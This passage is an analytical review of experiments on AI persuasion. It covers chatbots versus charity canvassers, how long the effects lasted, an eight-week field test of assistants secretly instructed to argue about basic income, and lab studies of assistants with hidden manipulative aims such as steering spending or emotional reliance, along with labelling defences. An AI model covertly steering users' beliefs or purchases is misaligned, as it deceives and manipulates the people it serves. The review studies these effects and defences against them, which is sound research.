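Tom Stafford, a University of Sheffield psychologist whose commentary Techdirt quotes, sees the importance of facts as "good news for human reasonableness". He argues that if persuasion requires evidence, then what people can be persuaded of depends on what someone can reasonably claim about reality. Stafford is right that the AI's advantage involves no mysterious technique. But his conclusion depends on people being able to tell evidence from statements that merely sound like it, and a correlation of 0.05 suggests that in these conversations they mostly could not.

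The harm this does depends on the model and on what it replaces. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so a voter who talks to a fairly accurate chatbot instead of reading a campaign leaflet might be better informed. The experiment did not measure what people would otherwise have read.

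### Asking for money

The fourth experiment tested whether AI's advantage extended from opinions to behaviour. Earlier work on petitions suggested it might not, because conversations full of information had been less effective at getting people to act.

The team chose a cause that favored the human canvassers. Canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, and 18 of the firm's canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Each participant talked to a canvasser, to Claude, or to an AI about something unrelated, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

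In the June version, people gave 17.2 pence more than the control group after talking to Claude (95% interval 11.3 to 23.1) and 6.4 pence more after talking to a canvasser (0.0 to 12.8). Claude raised 10.8 pence more per person than the canvassers (6.4 to 15.1). More people gave something after talking to Claude, and those who gave did so in larger amounts.

This effect was "nearly 3x" the canvassers' effect in the abstract of the June version and "more than 3x" in the November revision. The ratio is a poor way to express the result because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from almost nothing to 13 pence, so the ratio could be enormous or less than two. The difference in pence is much better established, and because participants were randomly assigned, it is a causal effect of talking to Claude instead of a canvasser.

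It is less clear why Claude did better. Participants rated their partner on seven techniques that might encourage giving, such as stirring emotion, asking for a small commitment first and helping people plan to donate. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, although its instructions mentioned only one. The team concludes that AI outperforms experts across a broad range of techniques. But participants who were impressed by a partner may have given that partner high marks for everything, in which case the ratings are weak evidence of what Claude did.

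Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts that AI's lead is robust in these experiments but argues that the paper overstates the donation result, since decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalise to ordinary giving. The objection is fair, because the firm's own donors had given an average of about £36.50 of their own money, whereas participants in the experiment had just received the pound as a bonus and could give some of it away without ending up worse off. The experiment shows that AI can change a small, real decision more than professionals can in a text chat. Only a trial with ordinary donors and sums would show whether a charity should replace its canvassers.

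### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the team invited everyone from the four experiments to a follow-up survey. The median gap since the conversations was ten months for the first two experiments, five months for the canvasser experiment, and four and a half months for the donation experiment. People from the first three experiments rated the same policies again.

Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points, so about 15% of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, so about 5% remained. AI's lead over humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. These figures combine people who answered after five months with people who answered after ten, so it is unclear when most of the change disappeared. Much of it may have disappeared early, since only about two fifths of the effect remained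 after one month in the 19-model experiments.

The team had not planned this survey when it registered the experiments, but it analysed the later ratings with the same statistical models it had registered for the immediate ones. This left less freedom to choose a favourable analysis.

About 2,782 of the roughly 4,055 people in the political experiments (69%) answered again. If the other 31% had kept none of the AI's effect, the average across everyone would be about 1.3 points instead of 1.9. If they had kept twice as much as those who answered, it would be about 2.5. In either case, most of the effect would still have disappeared.

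It is less certain that any effect remained, because a bias of a point or two could create or hide an effect of this size. For example, people who disliked being lectured by an AI might have ignored the invitation, which would make the AI's influence look more lasting than it was. Adjusting for each person's rating before the conversation removes only some of this bias. The people who returned do not seem to have been unusually easy to persuade, which is mildly reassuring. They had initially moved 12.9 points, almost exactly as far as AI moved people in the experiment with the canvassers.

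The follow-up also helps address the worry that participants in persuasion experiments give insincere answers. Five or ten months later, they have much less reason to please a persuader or the researchers, because they are filling in a questionnaire and many will have forgotten which side their conversation partner took. Unless the remaining 1.9 points come from who chose to answer the follow-up, they probably reflect a real change of opinion.

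The other 11 points are harder to interpret. Some people may have said on the day that they had changed their minds when they hadn't. Others may have been sincerely persuaded and then forgotten the arguments, heard the opposite case or drifted back to their friends' views. So the loss of 85% of the effect does not mean that 85% of it was insincere, and the near disappearance of the human persuaders' effect does not mean that they never really persuaded anyone. To distinguish these explanations, the experiment would need to measure sincerity on the day, for example with a choice that had real consequences.

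The donation experiment did include such a choice. In the follow-up, participants received a new £1 bonus and again decided how much to give to Save the Children. The team found no detectable effect of the earlier conversation. If 15% of Claude's original 17.2 pence effect had survived, about 2.6 pence would have remained. The experiment was too small to detect that, since even the original estimate was uncertain by about 6 pence in either direction. The result therefore does not show that the effect on donations faded faster than the effect on opinions.

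The fading may not matter much to a fundraiser, because the charity keeps the money people gave on the day. It matters more to a campaign that talks to voters in spring about an autumn election. But in most cases the follow-up tested only one conversation per issue, and Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should examine whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

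## Eight weeks of covert persuasion in ordinary chatbot use

In all the political experiments above, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen issue with a persuader. These experiments measure the effect of a persuasive conversation, but not how often one would happen if people used a chatbot for their own purposes. They also can't show how much a company could influence users by slipping arguments into conversations about other things. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to influence its users would presumably be more discreet. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much a discreet effort could change users' views.

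### The assistant and its hidden instruction

The team built a chatbot platform that ran on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic and had the usual features, including web search, file uploads and voice. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. For about four weeks, participants got used to the platform by doing paid tasks on it, such as planning trips. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

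In August 2026, the team randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,106 people used an unmodified assistant, and 1,422 used one with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The remaining 632 used the unmodified assistant and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey, while the other two groups chatted about autumn.

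The assistant was instructed to watch for conversations that already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It could then mention UBI in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. If no opening came up, it was to leave UBI out.

Participants used five-point scales to rate their agreement with three proposals: a universal basic income, a payment of about $1,500 a month to every adult citizen, and a guaranteed income for everyone. Their ratings therefore measure support for a policy, not how probable they thought a claim was. In each group, 81% of people answered the final survey, so dropouts are unlikely to have biased the comparison.

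### Why the team chose basic income

Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they wanted an issue on which covert persuasion had a good chance of working. Few Americans have settled views on UBI, and politicians in both parties have endorsed similar ideas. AI companies might also want to promote it, since a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive has studied guaranteed income as a response to unemployment caused by AI. Most importantly, UBI connects to everyday subjects. About 4.5% of conversations on the platform concerned everyday money and work and 1.8% concerned economic problems, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

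Even so, the assistant had few chances to bring up UBI. The team had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. All three groups got both features, so the comparison remained fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen the assistant mention UBI at least once. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

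Arguments against UBI were harder to work into a conversation than arguments for it. People whose assistant favoured UBI averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those whose assistant opposed it. Overall, UBI came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

### One percentage point against 21

The table gives the effects in the direction the assistant argued. The team compared the covert group with everyone who had used the unmodified assistant, using answers given before the chat in the final survey. They compared the overt group with the control group using answers given after that chat.

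| Measure | Eight covert weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised effect | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no item, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The single overt conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. The covert effect was only just statistically significant on the one-sided test the team had registered, and the weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no detectable effect. It is therefore hard to rule out a covert effect of zero, though the results do rule out one as large as the overt conversation's.

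For the yes-or-no item, the team treated the $1,500 payment as a hypothetical ballot proposal, counting supporters as yes votes and everyone else, including neutral people, as no votes. A supporter who moved to "neutral" therefore counted as a changed vote, which helps explain how a shift of half a point on a five-point scale became a shift of 21 percentage points. The team chose this coding after the experiment, and no one actually voted.

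The tenfold ratio also depends on timing. The team measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, but someone in the covert group might have last read about UBI weeks earlier. In the 19-model experiments, about two fifths of the effect of a political conversation remained after a month. If the overt effect here faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.14, roughly four times the covert effect. The team had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so we don't know how long either effect lasted.

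### The estimate for people the arguments reached

An obvious explanation for the small covert effect is that many people never heard the arguments. Political scientists often divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to the cost of winning votes by chatbot. Velez and colleagues used their data to estimate how much each step contributed to the small effect.

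The effect of 0.034 is an average over everyone in the covert group, including people whose assistant never argued about UBI. If the hidden instruction had no effect on those people, then

average effect = share reached × effect on those reached

The share reached is not the 60% who saw UBI mentioned, because the assistant sometimes mentioned it without arguing its assigned side. The team instead counted people with at least one conversation in which it did argue that side. Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised this share by 51 percentage points. The effect on those reached is therefore

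0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067

or 0.068 before rounding, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

The calculation assumes that the instruction changed opinions only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side. If a neutral mention of UBI also moved some people, 0.068 is too high because it includes movement that the arguments didn't cause. The calculation also assumes that the instruction didn't prevent anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard. That seems safe because fewer than 1% of the people with an unmodified assistant heard one.

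If the covert arguments had moved the people they reached as far as the overt conversation did, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. The rarity of the arguments therefore cuts the effect roughly in half. The observed effect of 0.034 is about five times smaller than 0.18, so most of the shortfall comes from the arguments' small effect on the people they reached.

One likely reason is that the arguments were brief. In a typical covert conversation that raised UBI, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. The effect may also have faded with time. The average covert effect was 0.099 among people who had an opening for a UBI conversation in the day before they finished the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the previous week. These people differed from the rest in how they used the platform, so the pattern is only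 suggestive.

The models were persuasive enough. In a test before launch, single conversations about UBI with the DeepSeek and Anthropic models had effects of 0.56 and 0.82. A hidden instruction can also work when people discuss the subject at length. Before the main experiment, the team paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was secretly instructed either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer detectable after nine, at about 0.03.

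Velez and colleagues also looked at whether people who heard more arguments were persuaded more. They replayed each person's earlier conversations through the covert assistant to predict how many openings for persuasion that person would provide. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but they were no more persuaded.

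That is only weak evidence that repetition has no effect. The covert group averaged about 1.2 persuasive conversations each, so the overall effect is roughly 0.03 standard deviations per conversation. One more conversation might add another 0.03, and a comparison between thirds of this sample is too imprecise to detect a difference that small. The experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if a person heard 20 or 50 such arguments.

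### What users noticed

Users of the covert assistant were somewhat more likely than the control group to say that it felt biased and that it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each of these differences was between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations, more than three times the effect on opinions about UBI. This would be a bad result for a company, since the hidden instruction put users off the product more than it changed their minds.

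However, the drawbacks appeared only in what people said. Trust in the platform did not fall detectably, and the covert group sent about as many messages as the others. That isn't very reassuring for the company, because participants earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. The payment would have kept many dissatisfied users from leaving. The team also added the questions about bias and persuasion shortly before the final survey and treats those results as exploratory.

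More forceful arguments would probably have been easier to notice. People rated the overt chat 1.55 standard deviations higher than the chat about autumn on how much it tried to persuade them. The team also generated overtly persuasive replies to messages that had led the covert assistant to mention UBI, then scored both sets of replies with software that predicts users' preferences. The covert replies scored higher. When the overt replies didn't mention UBI, the scores did not differ, so the political content seems to have made the replies less appealing.

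Suspicion may also weaken the persuasion itself. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. Participants who first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their side were persuaded less. But users of a covertly persuasive assistant get no such warning and have to notice for themselves that something is wrong.

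### How often people bring up politics

A covert persuader has the most opportunity when users raise the subject themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with its Claude chatbot from one week in late September. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Elections or voting accounted for 0.51%, and requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms.

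A small share of conversations can still involve a fairly large share of people. UBI came up in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations but reached 60% of its members. Suppose someone has ten conversations a week, and each has a 0.51% chance of being about an election. Over eight weeks, the chance of at least one such conversation is

1 − (1 − 0.0051)^80 ≈ 0.34

The true share of users is probably lower, because many of these conversations likely come from the same politically interested people. Their opinions also tend to be the hardest to change.

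These rates rise sharply near an election. On Election Day in November, about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The share about elections was around ten times as high as in September. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, another analysis of Anthropic's data, also found that people sought information more than recommendations.

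The exceptions were judicial races, ballot measures and other contests that attract little attention, where people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide. Voters may also have little other information about these contests. In the election studies described earlier, a conversation about a Massachusetts ballot measure changed people's views much more than one about Harris and Trump. An average over all conversations and weeks could therefore miss the occasions when a biased chatbot would have the most influence.

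While the field experiment was still running, Simon (2026) suggested in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that turning persuasive ability into real influence might be hard. Tadepalli went further and concluded that success in studies does not carry over to the real world, because there was no evidence of similar success there. Velez and colleagues provide better support for this view than a lack of evidence does, because they tried to persuade people in conditions close to ordinary use and measured the results, though they tested only one method on one issue.

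### Reasons the effect could be smaller or larger elsewhere

Several features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than usual. The team picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, paid people to keep chatting, and changed the platform to steer them toward economics. Opinions on abortion or a presidential race would have been firmer, and judging by the platform's data on abortion, the assistant might have had far fewer chances to persuade. The participants were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in their states overall, but it is hard to say which way that affects the result.

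Other features of the study probably reduced the effect. The instruction limited the assistant to a sentence or two per conversation, and the team did not train either model to persuade. In the 19-model experiments, choosing replies with a reward model made small open models considerably more persuasive but had much less effect on the companies' own models. A company could also slant the sources its chatbot retrieves, or favour one party's position across hundreds of issues instead of waiting for a single one to come up. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could detect a broad slant more easily, because it would change the chatbot's answers to many ordinary questions.

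Participants also had only about four weeks to get used to the assistant before the persuasion started, and the consent form told them they might encounter persuasive information. Many people have used the same chatbot for years with no such warning. The weekly survey asked participants for their opinion of UBI, which may have made them more alert to the subject or more inclined to repeat their previous answer.

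### Assistants with hidden motives in the laboratory

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of covert influence, seems at first to contradict the field experiment. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice about money, work, health, privacy or relationships. For most of them, the assistant had a secret aim. Some aims were harmful, such as steering the person toward spending more or relying on the assistant for emotional support. Others were prosocial, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after 5 to 10 exchanges, and their ratings changed by an average of nearly 16 points.

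That figure is an average absolute shift, which ignores the direction of each change. If one person goes up 10 points and another goes down 10, the average shift is zero but the average absolute shift is 10. So the figure is above zero whenever anyone's rating changes, for whatever reason.

The expected size of this effect is easy to calculate. If shifts follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, then

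average absolute shift = σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

The standard deviation in this study was about 22 points, so the average absolute shift would be about 17.6 even with no net persuasion. If the assistant had moved people an average of 10 points toward its aim, with the same spread, that figure would have risen only to about 19.3. An average absolute shift near 16 is therefore almost no evidence of whether the assistant persuaded anyone.

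The signed shifts, which count movement toward the hidden aim as positive, are more informative.

| Assistant's hidden aim | Given the person's profile | Not given the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10.4 | 9.7 |
| Prosocial | −0.4 | −2.8 |
| None | −0.5 | 3.5 |

Assistants with harmful aims moved people about 10 points, compared with an average of 1.5 for neutral assistants. So there was a real effect of perhaps 8 or 9 points, and knowing the person's values and personality added almost nothing to it. Shen and colleagues think the prosocial aims had little effect because people already agreed with them. (They also report an average of 5.8 points across all four groups with hidden aims. The figures in the table imply about 4.2, unless the prosocial shifts have their signs reversed, so the results for those two groups need some caution.)

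These ratings could reflect either how much participants agreed with a statement or how confident they were that it was true, because the slider ran from "Strongly disagree / definitely false" to "Strongly agree / definitely true". The study had no follow-up to test whether the shifts lasted beyond the session.

A later experiment with 488 people, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), found a larger signed shift. Everyone used an assistant with a harmful aim, and as a defence, half also saw live labels that pointed out its manipulative tactics and hidden motives. Beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the assistant's aim without the labels and 3.3 points with them.

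The first of those figures may be too high because of regression to the mean. The software offered people the topics on which their initial belief and confidence were lowest, and low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. Both groups should have drifted equally, so drift doesn't bias the 12-point difference between them. But if 3 points of each rise were drift, the assistant's real effect was about 12 points without the labels and almost nothing with them. The labels would then have removed nearly all of the effect, rather than the 78% that Smith and colleagues report. Some participants may also have held back from changing their rating simply because a notice told them the chatbot could be manipulative.

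It would be hard to give ordinary users this protection. The labels were accurate because the assistant recorded which tactic it was about to use, and a company secretly manipulating its users would be unlikely to publish that record. When a language model labeled the tactics from the conversation alone, its labels barely agreed with those of human judges.

The laboratory and field results are compatible, because the hidden aims in the laboratory concerned what the person had asked about. When someone asks how to manage their savings, an assistant with a financial motive can steer them throughout the conversation. The assistant in the field experiment had to wait for a chance to add a sentence or two about UBI. The small field effect is therefore good evidence about slipping a political cause into unrelated conversations, but much weaker evidence about a chatbot that steers people toward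 a product when they ask what to buy.

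## The results on a common scale

The seven cases measured different things in different units, so the table gives the main results of each in the unit the researchers used. "Points" are points on a 0 to 100 rating scale unless the cell is marked otherwise.

| Case | Type of question | Measure | Comparison group | Immediate effect | Follow-up and retention | True and false advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
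| Forecasting with an assistant | Quantities, checked weeks later | Size of the error | Users of an older chatbot told not to forecast | Error 24% lower with the good assistant, 28% lower with the noisy one | None | Which assistant did better depends on one question |
| Paid quiz with Claude | Two-option questions, including forecasts | Share of answers correct | People working alone | Up 12.2 or down 15.1 percentage points | None | No clear truth advantage (−2.9 percentage points) |
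| Repeated advice | Two-option puzzles | Share who switch to the assistant's answer | Assistants with other track records | 81% switched to right answers, 71% to wrong ones | None | Truth advantage of about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence, 17 at 90% |
| Conspiracy beliefs | Factual claims, mostly false | Credence | Unrelated chat, or people who heard the opposite case | Fall of 13 points among believers; 12 to 25 points either way among the undecided | Fall still present after two months | No consistent truth advantage unless the model had to be accurate |
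| Policies and elections | Policy opinions and choice of candidate | Agreement or preference | No persuasive chat (policies); people who heard the rival's case (US election) | About 8 to 12 points on policies with GPT-4o, 3 on Harris or Trump | 36 to 42% after a month (policies); about a third after 41 days (US election) | The most persuasive conversations were less accurate |
| AI against experts | Policy opinions | Agreement | Unrelated chat | About 13 points for AI, 7 for canvassers | About 14% after a median of ten months | Accurate and inaccurate claims about equally linked to persuasion |
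| Covert persuasion | Basic income | Agreement, on a five-point scale | Unmodified assistant | 0.05 scale points covertly, 0.49 in one overt chat | None for basic income | Not tested |

Several of these studies produced a figure close to 13, mostly by coincidence. In the quiz, Claude changed about 13.7% of answers in each direction. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the conversation lowered credence in a conspiracy theory by 13.2 points more than the control chat did. In the canvasser experiment, AI moved agreement with a policy by 12.8 points.

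These shifts are all about 13 points, but they are different kinds of change, so they don't show that a chatbot moves people equally on every subject. The quiz figure could mean that one answer in seven flipped and the rest stayed the same. Someone whose credence in a conspiracy theory falls from 80% to 67% still believes it, though the odds they give it have halved. A 13-point rise in agreement with a later pension age does not correspond to any change in odds.

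The fairest comparison in the table is between the 19-model experiments and the contest with experts. Both used the same scale to ask UK adults how much they agreed with policies, and both compared the people they tried to persuade with a control group. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people about 8.5 points and the March 2025 version 11.8, while the models in the later contest moved them about 13. Better models probably explain some of the increase. But the earlier experiments covered 707 issues, while the contest used ten that the debaters had chosen because they expected to argue them well. Those issues may also be easier for an AI to argue.

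The other results are harder to compare with these. The US election figure of 3 points combines movement toward both candidates, so the effect of one conversation was probably closer to 1.5 points. The repeated-advice experiments had no group that answered twice without advice, and the forecasting result measures accuracy rather than movement.

### One conversation in three units

Velez and colleagues gave the effect of their overt conversation about basic income in three ways: 0.36 standard deviations, 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no item. Dividing the scale points by the standardised effect recovers the standard deviation of the ratings:

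0.49 / 0.36 ≈ 1.36 scale points

A five-point scale has four steps from end to end, so the same shift on a 0 to 100 scale would be

0.49 / 4 × 100 ≈ 12 points

This is close to AI's effect in the contest with experts. But the basic-income chatbot always argued against the person's existing view, while many people in the contest already agreed with the policy, so their views had less room to shift.

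The 21 percentage points are the people who crossed the line between supporters and everyone else. If ratings followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations could move at most about 14% of people across any single line. The reported figure is higher partly because the yes-or-no item was only one of the three questions behind the 0.36, and partly because answers on a five-point item move in whole steps. The conversation also moved supporters (0.42 standard deviations) further than opponents (0.22), and supporters only had to drop to neutral to cross the line.

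The unit also changes the comparison between covert and overt persuasion. The overt effect was 21 times the covert one when measured in votes, instead of about ten times, but the covert effect on votes is too uncertain for the larger ratio to mean much.

AI's lead over human experts also looks larger when measured by the share of people who changed sides. On the agreement scale, AI led the various human groups by between 4.1 and 8.2 points. From the same conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who had initially opposed the policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, a lead of 16.5 percentage points.

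The November revision of their paper also gives another figure of about 21 percentage points, this one for Claude's effect on charitable giving (21.3, up from 17.2 in the June version). It is a share of the £1 bonus, so the average person gave about 21 pence more.

### Pooled estimates

Researchers who combine many experiments usually have to standardise the effects first. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) did this to compare AI with human persuaders. The researchers searched five databases up to May 22, 2025, for English-language papers with words such as "persuasive" and "AI" in the title. They included studies that compared AI and human persuasion directly, used separate groups of people or messages, measured some form of persuasiveness and reported enough statistics to calculate an effect.

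Seven of the 112 papers met these rules, providing 12 estimates from 17,422 participants. The team excluded another four because it couldn't get the necessary data. AI's average persuasive advantage over humans was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. About 76% of the variation between the estimates was beyond what chance would explain, so the average hides real differences between studies.

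The 12 estimates also use very different outcome measures. One is compliance in the paid quiz, where Claude's lead (67.5% against 59.9%) equals roughly 0.18 standard deviations under a standard conversion. Most of the others are ratings of attitudes or policy support, and two are ratings of how effective people thought a message was. The review included no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the estimates come from single written messages.

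Hölbling and colleagues then tested whether the model, the topic or the format (a single message or a conversation) explained the variation between studies. None made a significant difference on its own. Together they seemed to explain 82% of the variation, and conversation favoured AI by about half a standard deviation more than single messages did. But this analysis fits six coefficients to 12 data points, and the team warns that it may be overfitting. One reason for doubt is that it rates GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as more persuasive, relative to humans, than GPT-4. The paper also lists five estimates from conversations but uses only four when it tests the effect of conversation alone.

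Based on this pattern, Tadepalli attributes AI's lead in newer studies to their use of frontier models in live conversation. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis supports it only weakly. Randomised comparisons provide better evidence. In the 19-model experiments, conversation with GPT-4o had an effect 2.9 points larger than that of a written message. In the contest with experts, AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies.

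The newer leads are also consistent with the pooled result. If agreement ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, AI's lead of 4.6 to 8.2 points over the uncoached human groups is about 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations. This is above the pooled interval, but that interval describes the average of a mixed set of older studies, and individual studies can fall well outside it.

The AI Trials Observatory, which Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg released in November 2026, provides a different kind of pooled figure. It is a living review, updated as new trials appear, of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of beliefs. That scope leaves out ratings of policy support, which can't be accurate or inaccurate. Velez and colleagues cite its average for conversations about conspiracy theories, a fall in belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

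The Observatory's 0.45 can't be compared directly with the meta-analysis's 0.02. The first is the effect of talking to an AI, while the second is the difference in effect between an AI and a human who are both trying to persuade. That difference could be near zero even if both have a large effect.

The 0.45 is also hard to convert to points, because the result depends on which standard deviation is used. With those from the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, it would be 7 points using the ratings before the conversation and 11 using those after it. For the same reason, comparing 0.45 for conspiracy theories with 0.36 for basic income does not show which beliefs are easier to move. An average also does not show how much the nine trials differ. In the trials by Costello and colleagues alone, the effects range from about 7 points for theories about recent events to about 13 for theories people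 had chosen themselves.

Reviews of AI-written misinformation are less relevant here. One from the International Panel on the Information Environment, described in the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, combines 60 effects from 24 publications and 33,801 participants. More recent studies in the review found that people rated AI-generated text as more accurate and credible. But the review covers misinformation in general rather than conversations, and people can find a text credible without changing their minds.

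### How much lasted

Retention varies even more than the immediate effects. Most or all of the fall in conspiracy belief seems to have lasted two months, while well under half of the effect on policy opinions lasted one month. The table shows the follow-ups from which retention can be calculated directly, including a side experiment by Velez and colleagues in which a chatbot praised social media instead of giving a balanced account.

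| Persuasion | Time since | Effect on the day | Effect later | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided chat about social media | 3 weeks | 0.168 SD | 0.101 SD | 60% |
| The same | 9 weeks | 0.168 SD | about 0.03 SD | about 18% |
| GPT-4o on policies, two sets of conversations | 1 month | 8.8 and 9.0 points | 3.2 and 3.8 points | 36% and 42% |
| GPT-4o's written message on policies | 1 month | 6.1 points | 3.0 points | 49% |
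| AI in the contest with experts | Median 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Humans in the same contest | Median 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

These retention percentages are imprecise. The later effect for AI in the contest has an interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so retention could be anywhere from 3% to 26%, even ignoring the uncertainty in the first measurement. The interval for human persuaders also reaches 26%. Retention can also look poor because the immediate effect was large. GPT-4o's written message kept a larger share of its effect than the conversations did, but the remaining effect was 3 to 4 points for all three.

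Time alone cannot explain the spread, since conspiracy beliefs held up better after two months than policy opinions did after one. A single forgetting curve could not fall to 40% in the first month and then rise in the second. The political results alone do decline with longer delays, but they come from experiments with different models, issues and participants, so a curve drawn through them would reflect those differences as well as forgetting.

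Dropout is a poor explanation for the low figure at ten months. About 69% of the people in the contest's political experiments returned, and they kept 1.9 of their original 13 points. For 40% of the effect to have lasted across all participants, those who didn't return would have had to keep about 12 points. People who had talked to AI returned at a similar rate to those who had talked to humans, and AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points held up when Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for differences in who came back.

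The choice of control group could matter more. Suppose a conversation lowers a rating by 10 points and regression to the mean lowers it by another 3. A month later, 4 of the 10 points remain, as do all 3 points from regression. A researcher who compared only the ratings before and after would calculate retention as 7/13, or 54%, when the true figure is 4/10, or 40%. This is a particular risk with people selected for strong beliefs, as in the 2024 conspiracy study. But that study's control group was selected in the same way and should have regressed equally, so regression probably doesn't explain the high retention.

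Subject matter is a more likely cause. A conspiracy theory often rests on a few pieces of evidence, and someone who learns what is wrong with them may rarely hear those criticisms answered. Support for a policy depends on many considerations, and people continue to hear the other side from friends, the news and political campaigns. Participants in the US election experiment, for example, spent the following weeks in the middle of a presidential campaign. But none of these teams recorded what people read or heard afterward, so the role of new information is a guess.

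Another possibility is that AI's long, rapid replies leave people little time to think of objections. Psychologists have found that opinions formed with less thought tend to fade faster, so if this explanation is right, AI's effects should fade faster than those of human persuaders, who write shorter messages more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. The intervals are wide, so the test is weak, but nothing in the follow-up suggests that AI's influence is unusually short-lived.

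### Where the truth had an advantage

True claims did not consistently persuade better than false ones, although people's partial ability to tell strong arguments from weak ones is a reason to expect them to. In the paid quiz, the truth advantage was −2.9 percentage points for Claude and about −9 for DeepSeek, but Claude's became +4.4 when the easiest questions were excluded. The advantage was about +10 points in the repeated-advice experiments. For conspiracy theories, it ranged from −6 to +9 points, depending on the model.

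Prior confidence accounts for some of this. In the repeated-advice experiments, the advantage was clear only among confident people. The experiments with arguments for and against conspiracy theories included only undecided people, so their lack of a consistent advantage fits this explanation but does not test it. Confidence offers limited protection, however. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, roughly three in ten quiz takers chose it even on the easiest questions.

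A second possibility is that more good evidence exists for true claims. This should help the truth only if the persuader has to rely on real evidence, and a model that is free to invent evidence does not. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) make this the main qualification to their result in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, the July revision of their paper on using AI to strengthen or weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Instructing the model to use only accurate information weakened its case for the theories but not its case against them.

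With that instruction, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by about 4.3 points on average, compared with 12 without it. The rise was about 7.5 points when the model promoted the theory, so weaker arguments account for about 4.5 points of the difference. The other 3.2 points come from conversations in which it did not promote the theory. This split is rough, because the two figures come from separate experiments and the model may have declined to promote the theories that were hardest to defend. Still, a large part of this truth advantage came from what the model argued, not from people's ability to recognize false claims.

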